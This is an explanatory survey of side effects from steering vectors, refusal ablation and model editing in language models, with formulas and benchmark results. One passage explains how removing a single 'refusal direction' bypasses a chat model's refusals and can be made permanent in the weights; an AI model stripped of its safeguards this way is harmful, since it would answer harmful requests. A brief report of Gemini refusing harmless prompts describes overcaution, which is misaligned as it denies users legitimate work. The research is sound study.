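# Side effects of applying the same behavioral change to every input of a language model

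## What it means to apply the same change to every input

A fixed intervention on a language model is a change to its internal workings that follows the same rule whatever text the model receives. Engineers and researchers use such changes to make a model more truthful or less toxic, to stop it declining requests, or to replace an outdated fact. The changes take few resources to make and often achieve their immediate purpose. They also apply to inputs where nobody wanted them, and their effects there are harder to determine.

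Google had a similar problem with an image generator. In February 2024, it stopped its Gemini chatbot from producing pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests that already determine who should appear, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting. In *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, AP described pictures of a Black woman as a US founding father and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, although its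 reporters could not verify the prompts used to make them.

The second fault Raghavan named was that the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts outright. Raghavan did not say how the model was tuned, so the episode is an analogy for a fixed intervention, not a documented case of one. The repair took about six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that it would gradually bring back pictures of people with a newer image model, and mentioned better evaluation sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) among the improvements.

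### Activations, layers and directions

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) explains for newcomers how a language model processes text as numbers. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every list, partly by drawing in information from other tokens. As a result, "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

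An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the early work, an activation has 1,600 numbers. Activations differ from input to input, but the model computes them all with the same weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

Two numbers fix a point on a map, and north-east is a direction on that map. In the same way, 1,600 numbers fix a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, which also has directions. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction. For example, in Word2Vec, an early system for turning words into lists of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Distance along a direction can also carry information, so that the further an activation lies along a direction for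 sentiment, the more positive the meaning.

It is disputed how many concepts correspond to directions. Braun distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts correspond approximately to directions from the strong claim that nearly all do, and judges the strong claim almost certainly false for current language models. Even a concept with a clear direction may be entangled with another, which means that their directions are not at right angles and shifting one concept also shifts the other. In word embeddings like Word2Vec, gender was entangled with occupation, so "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" came out near "homemaker". Some entanglement probably belongs to the concepts themselves, since toxic text usually has a negative tone.

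### Steering, refusal ablation and model editing

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and very simple way to do this. It builds on work by Subramani and colleagues, who had extracted steering vectors by optimization the year before. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model produced an insult, while the steered model produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Later methods usually average the difference over many contrasting examples.

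Steering is attractive partly because it leaves the weights unchanged and this version needs only two prompts. It also offers more control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a steering vector has an adjustable strength, whereas a written instruction offers no explicit way to turn a behavior up or down by degrees. A vector's operating point is the layer and strength at which it is applied.

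Refusal ablation removes a single direction from every activation of a chat model. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, and in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues reported that this behavior depends on one direction and that removing it bypasses refusal. Researchers use the technique to study how refusal works and what a model will do without it. Other people want a model that answers everything, and they can make the removal permanent through an equivalent change to the weights. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), however, cites evidence that refusal has several dimensions, and adds that the model's representation of its own persona, in the late layers, affects whether a refusal appears in the output.

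Model editing changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen fact. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, describe it as a way to correct particular errors and outdated facts without full-scale training. Zhu and colleagues tried constrained retraining on single facts in 2020, and De Cao and colleagues trained a second network to predict the necessary weight changes in 2021. Most later work builds on or disputes ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME rewrites one weight matrix in one middle layer so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises the possibility that such edits succeed through hidden shortcuts, of the kind that adversarial attacks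 exploit, and not through the meaning of the fact.

### The same rule and the same effect

A "universal" method can be one that applies the same rule to every input or one that has the same effect on every input. In their basic forms, steering, refusal ablation and model editing all apply the same rule to every input. Whether their effect is also the same has to be measured, and often it is not.

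A perfect model edit would run on every input but change almost none of the outputs. Tokens from every input pass through the matrix that ROME rewrites, even when the text doesn't mention the edited subject, such as the Space Needle. But the rewritten part is designed to respond strongly to activations that represent that subject and weakly to others. Refusal ablation also affects inputs unevenly, because it removes each activation's component along the refusal direction, which can be large or zero.

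Steering adds the same vector to every input, but the results still differ. Turner and colleagues made a vector for the topic of weddings and tested it on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. The vector lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity on sentences about weddings and left it roughly unchanged on other sentences. But when the model wrote its own text with the vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of continuations turned to weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. Whether the effect looks selective can therefore depend on how it is measured.

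A vector's effect on the behavior it is meant to change also varies from input to input. Braun, drawing on earlier work by Tan and colleagues, notes that a vector can help on average while doing nothing for some inputs and pushing others the wrong way. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this variation to the fact that the activations associated with one concept lie in several separate regions, each with a different best direction. A single direction averages over these regions, so it can correct one input too much and another too little.

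Sometimes the effect is instead too uniform. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) give the example of a change that brings pears into every output, even when the prompt has nothing to do with fruit. They object that ordinary steering assumes every input needs it, and propose an input-dependent intervention, meaning one whose presence, strength or direction varies with the input or token. Google's rule was also too uniform, because a range of people suited the dog walker but not the German soldiers.

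### Terms for what changes

The target behavior is the behavior an intervention is meant to change, and efficacy is how much the intervention changes it. To measure efficacy in steering, Yang and colleagues have a second language model grade each response 0, 1 or 2 on how clearly it expresses the target concept. For editing, Meng and colleagues count how often the new answer becomes more probable than the old one.

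A side effect is any change in capability or behavior other than the intended one, whether welcome or not. Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's test score from the original model's, so a positive number means damage and a negative number means improvement. Specificity is how far an intervention leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers who edit models often call it locality, but they define it differently. Ye and colleagues include both unrelated knowledge and general capabilities. *SCAN* (2026) separates the two, using "locality" for predictions about facts outside the edit and "general ability" for performance on broad tests.

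Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build or test an intervention and the inputs it is later applied to. They may differ in subject, format or language. For instance, Yang and colleagues measure the benefit of steering on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, then divide the average benefit in the other four languages by the benefit in English. A result of 1 means that the benefit carried over in full.

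KL divergence measures how far the changed model's probabilities for the next token differ from the original's. With P for the changed model's probabilities and Q for the original's, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log [P(t) / Q(t)],

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the changed model gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is about 0.51. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so a figure means little unless one knows which way round the researchers calculated it. Nor does the number reveal whether the change was for the better. Meng and colleagues use KL divergence while constructing an edit: they penalize changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower can move to Paris without ceasing to be a tower.

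Three standard tests recur in work on side effects:

- MMLU tests knowledge, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.
- GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning, with grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with questions that tend to draw them out.

Wang and colleagues multiply the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score well for truthfulness by answering "I don't know" to every question.

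### When a loss is silent

Users complained about Google's failure because they could see it in the pictures. A loss can easily go unnoticed when the target behavior improves, the text still reads well, and nobody tests what got worse.

Meng and colleagues give a small example of each kind. They compared several methods of editing GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. With an older method, KE, the model's text about Curie broke down into repetitions of the word "medicine", which any reader would notice. With another, MEND, the model produced a fluent sentence that also placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine, with expertise in the immune system. Before the edit it had called Millikan an astronomer, which was not quite right either. But the edit, which never mentioned Millikan, caused a new error that a reader who did not already know his field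 would have no reason to suspect. A third method, ROME, did not change the field the model gave for Millikan.

Checking a few unrelated facts may not expose such an error. Meng and colleagues found that the specificity score of an existing test, zsRE, was insensitive to damage because the test draws its unrelated facts from an enormous range, while the harm tends to fall on subjects closely related to the edited one. They built a new set of 21,919 records, CounterFact, which includes questions about those related subjects. Tests of steering can also miss damage. Yang and colleagues observe that AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, checks for side effects only in fluency and in whether the response follows the instruction. A steered model could therefore lose much of its ability to do arithmetic without lowering its AxBench score.

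## What the mathematics of a fixed change predicts

Steering, refusal ablation and model editing can each be written as one line of algebra. The formulas predict which inputs a change will affect and how much, and they show why some side effects are hard to avoid.

### Three formulas

Let h be an activation before the change and h′ the same activation after it. The dot product a·b multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. If one list is a unit vector (a vector of length 1), the dot product is how far the other list extends along it.

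Steering adds a multiple of a vector v. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the new activation as

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength. Directional ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along a unit vector r, an operation known as projection:

h′ = h − (r·h)r.

An edit like ROME's changes a weight matrix W instead of an activation. The simplest such change, called rank-one, uses two vectors, u and k:

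W′ = W + u kᵀ.

The layer multiplies its input q, known as the key, by the matrix W. After the edit, the output is Wq + u(k·q), so the edit adds the vector u scaled by the dot product of k and q.

The table applies all three to the inputs (3, 1) and (0, 2). The vectors v, r and k are all (1, 0), and the steering strength is 2.

| Operation | Input (3, 1) | Input (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | becomes (5, 1), a move of 2 | becomes (2, 2), a move of 2 |
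| Projection | becomes (0, 1), a move of 3 | stays at (0, 2) |
| Rank-one edit | output gains 3u | output stays the same |

Addition moves both inputs equally. Projection moves each input in proportion to its component along r, and the edit moves the output in proportion to the input's overlap with the key k. The edit therefore affects any input that overlaps with k, including unrelated ones. For example, an input of (0.5, 2) would receive 0.5u even if it had nothing to do with the edited fact. These unintended changes can add up over many edits.

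Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and weight changes into a single formula. A layer computes Wh + b, where the bias b is constant. Steering changes only b, so it adds the same term for every input, whereas a weight change ΔW adds ΔW·h, which varies with the input. Projection is a rank-one weight change with u = −r and k = r, which is why people can make refusal ablation permanent by rewriting weights.

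### Why one constant cannot suit every input

Suppose that an input x needs a shift of d(x) along some direction to produce the right behavior, but every input gets the same shift c. The mean squared error is

E[(d − c)²] = Var(d) + (c − E[d])²,

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The last term vanishes when c equals the mean of d. The variance does not depend on c at all, so it is the error that even the best constant leaves over.

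Suppose 10% of inputs need a change of strength 10 and the other 90% need none. With no steering, the mean squared error is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The best constant change is the mean, 1, which only reduces the error to 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. A constant change of 10 is exactly right for the inputs that need it, but it raises the overall error to 0.9 × 100 = 90, nine times the error with no steering. A developer who tested only the inputs that need the change would miss this increase, because the error on those inputs is zero.

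These figures depend on squaring the error, which penalizes large misses heavily. With absolute error, the best constant is the median of d, which is zero here, so the best constant leaves the model unchanged.

The effect of a given shift varies, although the calculation also assumes that it is the same everywhere. A model computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit, with the other logits unchanged, raises the token's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only about 7%.

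Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a more general result for a simplified model in which a single matrix turns each context's activation into logits. As the strength of the change increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. Each token's logit grows at its own constant rate M, so its probability p changes at the rate p(M − M̄), where M̄ is the average of all tokens' rates weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability therefore rises while M is greater than M̄ and falls once M̄ is greater than M. M̄ increases as tokens with faster-growing logits gain probability, and it eventually exceeds every rate except the highest.

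The position of the peak depends on the context, so a strength that makes a word most likely after one prompt can be too high or too low after another. The proof assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that every context contains only one concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they found the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models.

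Wang and colleagues argue that inputs can also need shifts in different directions. *Curveball Steering* (2026) supports this, finding that steering vectors computed for separate clusters of activations deviated substantially from the single overall vector. As with plain numbers, the mean of the required shifts is the best single vector, and their spread around it is the remaining error.

### Directions that serve several behaviors

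When two directions are entangled, the formulas give the size of the side effect. Suppose a second behavior depends on how far activations extend along a unit vector f. Steering changes that distance by α(f·v). If v is also a unit vector and f·v = 0.3, steering with α = 10 moves every activation 3 units along f. Projection changes the distance by −(r·h)(f·r), so it disturbs the second behavior only on inputs whose activations have a nonzero component along r. An edit changes the distance at the layer's output by (f·u)(k·q).

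Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Some overlap of this kind is inevitable. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more concepts than that as directions must let some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) point out in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that superposition can contaminate the steering vector itself, because a vector estimated from a limited set of examples also picks up other features that happen to occur in them.

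Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn the idea of overlap into a measure. For a shift δ, they define collateral damage as the average squared change along all meaningful directions f other than the target:

E[(f·δ)²] = δᵀΣδ, with Σ = E[f fᵀ].

If nine out of ten such directions point north and one points east, the predicted side effect is 0.9 for a step of length 1 to the north and 0.1 for an equally long step to the east. Ordinary steering treats the two steps as equally disruptive. Since nobody has a complete list of the directions, Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from a model's activations on general text. That gives the most weight to directions the model uses often or strongly, which may not be the ones a particular user cares about. Overlap is also only a first approximation, and the similarity between two steering vectors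 has sometimes failed to predict how steering one behavior changes the other.

### Activations outside the usual range

The activations a model computes for ordinary text seem to occupy only a small part of the available space. Researchers often call this part a manifold, a surface that may be curved. The later layers learned to process activations on or near it. One hypothesis from Braun is that strong steering does damage by pushing activations off the manifold, so that later layers receive inputs unlike any in training and produce incoherent text.

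According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often needs to be about as long as the activation it is added to, or longer. Adding a vector of equal length at right angles to an activation turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer.

On a curved manifold, the path matters as well as the distance. For example, if the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside, where no day's activations lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight and curved paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line took the model's output probabilities far from their usual range, while steering along a curve fitted to the activations moved them smoothly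 from one answer to the next, in order.

Projection can also move activations out of their usual range, even though it only removes their component along r. If that component is between 4 and 6 for all ordinary activations, setting it to zero puts every activation outside the range the later layers were trained on.

Xu and colleagues looked for the resulting loss of ability in two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They distinguished preference, the tendency toward the target concept, from utility, the ability to give a coherent and relevant answer whether or not it favors that concept. With both weight changes and steering vectors, utility was highest when the strength was close to zero and declined as it grew in either direction. They then derived a curve from the assumption that utility falls with distance from the manifold, and it typically accounted for more than 97% of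 the variation in utility. This close fit is weaker evidence for the assumption than it may seem, because the curve has several adjustable parameters and takes the steering strength as its input, not a measured distance from the manifold.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt can produce exactly the same activation as steering does. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shift almost never lands exactly on one. But the theorem applies to tiny shifts as well as large ones, so it does not establish that steered activations are far enough out of range to cause harm. When Mishra and colleagues searched for the prompt whose activations came closest to the steered ones in three small models, they mostly recovered the original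 prompt.

### Braun's tests of why steering is unreliable

If the variance argument is right, a steering vector should work better when the examples it is built from agree with one another. Braun tested this on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set covering one behavior. One set tests for short-sightedness with questions such as whether to take $10 now or $100 after a week.

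For each behavior, Braun gave the model 250 questions, each once with the answer that shows the behavior and once with the answer that does not. Braun subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the 250 differences to get the steering vector. No other single vector has a smaller mean squared distance from those differences, so this one is the best constant in the sense used above. Braun then added the vector while the model answered 500 new questions and measured how the gap between the logits of the two answers changed.

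For about a third of the questions, the gap moved the wrong way. The proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. Two geometric properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector would work:

- Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
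- Separability is the distance between the average activations for the two answers, measured along the steering direction and divided by their typical spread.

Higher values of either went with larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, and the correlations were statistically significant.

Braun concludes that the main problem is inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent size. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied by similar amounts for behaviors that were easy and hard to steer. But when the differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel, which shortens their mean, the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviors and more than four times as long for the hardest. If the differences for one behavior all have roughly the same length, a ratio of 2 means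 that the vector leaves 75% of their mean squared length unexplained, and a ratio of 4 means about 94%. Much of that remainder is probably irrelevant to the behavior, since the vectors for the easiest behaviors worked fairly well despite it.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and with every kind, steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. Vectors trained for the same behavior on different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but behaviors that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others.

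One of Braun's supporting results is that, even for behaviors that were hard to steer, classifiers found directions that separated the activations for the two answers with little or no overlap. This is less informative than it looks, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, however they are labeled.

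Bhattarai and Alhanai tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the rate at which the gap between the two logits grows with steering strength. Across the models, its correlation with directional agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, and its correlation with a signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. This ratio divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the activations within the two groups. A linear relationship with directional agreement therefore accounts for about 40% to 67% of the variation in steerability, and one with the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for about 48% to 67%. The correlations remained between 0.65 and 0.74 when they pooled the models and controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

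Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations with a known true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the mean difference recovered that direction. This supports Braun's explanation, although they caution that their results are correlations and that a third factor could produce both good separation and good steering.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, instead trace the unreliability to a small part of the steering vector. They measured curvature, which is how quickly the effect of a small push changes as the push continues. Where curvature is high, a push that helps at first can soon have the opposite effect. Removing the high-curvature part typically shortened the vector by less than 3% and turned it by no more than about 13 degrees, yet it reduced the curvature along the vector by a median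 factor of four. In every condition they tested, steering along high-curvature directions alone moved between 53% and 100% of inputs the wrong way. Both explanations could be correct, since averaging over conflicting examples might introduce these directions into the vector.

### Which capability will suffer, and how much

Directional agreement and separability help predict whether the target behavior will change, but not what else will. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test the fluency of freely written text, and they warn that better separation could make a model easier to steer but worse at other tasks. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter account of Braun's experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) call for tests of how the different training prompts affect scores on unrelated benchmarks such as MMLU.

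*FishBack* (2026) estimates the total change that a small shift δ causes in a model's prediction as ½ δᵀGδ, where the matrix G describes how sensitive the prediction is to shifts in each direction. Doubling a small shift therefore quadruples the change. The formula measures only the size of the change, not whether the prediction has become worse.

The collateral damage measure comes closer to a forecast. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nguyen and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy on six benchmarks was below −0.9, so scores fell almost linearly as collateral damage rose. This is strong evidence that geometry can track the size of a loss, but it comes from one model. The correlation also doesn't give the number of points lost for a given amount of damage, which can only be found by first running the benchmark at several strengths of the change.

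Predicting which capability will suffer is harder. It requires knowing which directions arithmetic, translation or medical advice depends on, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it is impossible to list every meaningful direction. It also requires tracing the shift through every later layer, where its effect is no longer proportional to its size. Two changes with the same total collateral damage could harm different abilities, and the only way to find out which is to test them directly.

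## Capability tests on steered models

The most direct way to find out what steering damages is to run the same tests on a model with and without steering. In the broadest comparison of this kind, Yang and colleagues used a set of 15 measurements called SteerScope to compare 23 ways of changing a model's behavior. They used two of Google's open models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it.

### How SteerScope scores a method

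Each method had to make a model include a chosen concept in its answers, whatever the question. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of example responses, each with one expressing the concept and one avoiding it. The simplest method, DiffMean, steers with the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of response. Other methods train a vector to produce the desired text. A few are input-dependent, such as A-PSR, which steers every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. Instead of steering activations, two methods use written instructions and two retrain weights on the examples.

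One of the 15 measurements is efficacy, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grades from 0 to 2. Eleven others cover side effects. Two of these are fluency and relevance to the user's instruction, which GPT-4o-mini grades on the same scale. Seven come from benchmarks that test knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy mathematics (MATH), exact instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and social bias, which has two scores. The other two side-effect measurements record how often the steered model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The remaining three of the 15 cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples.

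Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the results, so a gain on one test can offset a loss on another. After this scaling, a fall of 0.4 in relevance counts the same as a fall of 20 percentage points on MMLU. A combined score of 0.10 means that the eleven measurements worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

A single strength is a poor basis for comparing methods, because almost any vector seems harmless when it is weak and damaging when it is strong. Yang and colleagues therefore ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plotted a curve of effectiveness against side effects for each method. When they needed a single strength for a method, they chose the one with the best overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the scores for concept expression, relevance and fluency. An answer that scores 2, 2 and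 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall.

### Steering compared with prompting

In the main prompting baseline, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept, which is placed before the user's question. On both Gemma models, any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than this baseline also had a larger combined side effect. A-PSR, for instance, raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, but that score includes only two of the eleven side effects.

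Despite this finding, steering may still be better than prompting for some purposes. It can reach a higher concept score if the user accepts the damage, and a weaker vector may do less harm than prompting, though it also achieves less.

The result also depends a little on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues recalculated the combined score with a million random sets of weights. For more than 99.8% of these sets, no other method at any strength had both a higher concept score and a smaller combined side effect than prompting. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measurements, the proportion fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities could therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

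Steering methods that train a vector generally had better trade-offs than those that compute one directly from activations. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training accounts for the text the steered model produces, while computing a difference of averages does not.

### Which abilities fell

Relevance usually fell more than fluency. On English instructions, this was true of all 13 methods with a substantial overall gain on the smaller model. With A-PSR, relevance fell by 0.484 and fluency by only 0.068, so the answers still read well but had less to do with the question. Some of that loss may come from the task itself, which requires the concept even where it doesn't fit. But prompting had the same requirement and reduced relevance by only 0.111.

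Yang and colleagues give exact losses for relevance and fluency but plot the other nine side effects only as curves. On the larger model, A-PSR lost about 10% of the scale in relevance and 5% in fluency. If the average loss over all eleven was 12%, the other nine losses must have averaged about 13%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of concepts and instructions, but it suggests that much of the damage was of kinds AxBench does not measure.

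A method that did well on one side effect did not always do well on the others. The rankings agreed more on the larger model, except for the ranking on refusals of harmless requests, which had a weak or negative correlation with most of the others.

Weak steering sometimes improved other scores. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors and reran just one benchmark, MMLU, on only the smaller model. Some of the gains disappeared or became losses. If any small disturbance helped, the reversed vectors should have helped too, so the improvement probably came from a link between the steered concept and the tested ability.

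The choice of training examples can matter as much as the choice of method. Yang and colleagues built DiffMean vectors for the smaller model from five different sets of 24 examples. The average overall gain was 0.027, with a typical variation of 0.039 between sets. A-PSR gained 0.628, with a variation of 0.119.

### The same vectors in other languages

A steered model may be asked questions in languages that nobody used when choosing the strength. Yang and colleagues kept each method's strength fixed and gave the models the same 20 instructions for each of 50 concepts in English and the four other languages. They compared every steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so that a general weakness in Korean, for example, would not count as a side effect.

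With DiffMean on the smaller model, steering increased concept expression by 0.314 in English and by an average of 0.309 in the other four languages. But relevance fell by 0.265 in English and 0.606 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.260 and 0.578. A developer who tested only concept expression in Spanish or Korean would have missed these larger losses.

The table compares DiffMean with prompting and three other steering methods. HyperSteer trains a network that generates a vector from a description of the concept and the model's current activations. FLAS trains a network that moves activations toward a described concept in several steps. In each pair of numbers, the first is for English and the second is the average for the other languages. The last column is the share of the overall gain in English that carried over to the other languages.

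| Method | Model | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2B | 0.957 / 1.029 | 0.111 / 0.197 | 0.014 / 0.016 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 2B | 1.312 / 1.339 | 0.484 / 0.585 | 0.068 / 0.047 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 2B | 0.793 / 0.800 | 0.343 / 0.721 | 0.156 / 0.446 | 0.57 |
| DiffMean | 2B | 0.314 / 0.309 | 0.265 / 0.606 | 0.260 / 0.578 | 0.46 |
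| FLAS | 2B | 1.061 / 0.465 | 0.671 / 0.572 | 0.146 / 0.281 | 0.43 |
| Prompting | 9B | 1.084 / 1.083 | 0.038 / 0.079 | 0.042 / 0.031 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 9B | 1.410 / 1.420 | 0.198 / 0.270 | 0.104 / 0.051 | 0.96 |
| HyperSteer | 9B | 1.246 / 1.317 | 0.442 / 0.820 | 0.092 / 0.199 | 0.76 |
| DiffMean | 9B | 0.457 / 0.536 | 0.379 / 0.666 | 0.138 / 0.202 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 9B | 1.150 / 1.011 | 0.412 / 0.708 | 0.183 / 0.311 | 0.70 |

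Of the 13 methods with a substantial gain in English on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. FLAS was one of the exceptions on relevance, probably because it had less than half its usual effect on the concept and so was less likely to pull answers off topic. On the larger model, 14 of 15 methods reduced relevance more in the other languages.

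The last column can be misleading on its own. DiffMean kept 88% of its overall gain on the larger model, but its loss of relevance grew by three quarters. A stronger effect on the concept offset part of that loss in the overall score.

### Accuracy under Auto Steer

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a commercial steering tool from Goodfire, on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. A user describes a behavior in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it. Auto Steer then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find features that distinguish the two groups. It outputs a short list of these features and the values to set them to.

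Sprejer and colleagues asked for 14 behaviors, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning for coherence and for the requested behavior.

| Model | Condition | Behavior (of 5) | Coherence (of 5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
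| 8B | Unchanged | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompted | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Steered | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Prompted and steered | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | Unchanged | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompted | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Steered | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Prompted and steered | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The 8B model's accuracy was 46% with steering, compared with 66% with a simple prompt. The 70B model's accuracy was 73% with steering, compared with 87% with a simple prompt. Relative to the unchanged models, steering lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the 8B model and 12 on the 70B model.

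The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. Steering the 8B model to be concise or diplomatic left its MMLU accuracy at 60.8%. Steering it to be humorous reduced accuracy to 32.2%, and steering it to be educational reduced it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing at random among four options. MMLU questions already call for a concise, formal style, so the more harmful vectors were mostly those that pushed the model toward a style it would not otherwise have used.

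Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviors, because prompting for the same behaviors left accuracy intact. This comparison is hard to interpret because the prompts did not change behavior much. On the 70B model, prompting raised the behavior score by only 0.02, compared with 0.48 for steering. A prompt that barely changes how a model writes would be unlikely to damage its reasoning. SteerScope's curves are better evidence because they take efficacy into account.

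It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy was lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it did not give its answer in the required format, and incoherent responses often failed this way. They argue that steering disrupts the reasoning itself, and point out that less coherent responses were more often wrong. But the correlation was only about 0.3, so coherence accounts for about 9% of the variation in correctness. The distinction may not matter much to a user, because a garbled answer is no more useful than a wrong one.

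### Why early tests found little loss

The early papers on steering were more optimistic. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method preserved performance on unrelated tasks. They tested this with only the wedding vector, on ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences in which the model has to supply a fact. The vector had a negligible effect on how often the right word was among the model's top guesses. They acknowledged that they had not examined reasoning, and in their sentiment experiments, steering made the text 1.5 to 3 times less fluent by a measure based on perplexity.

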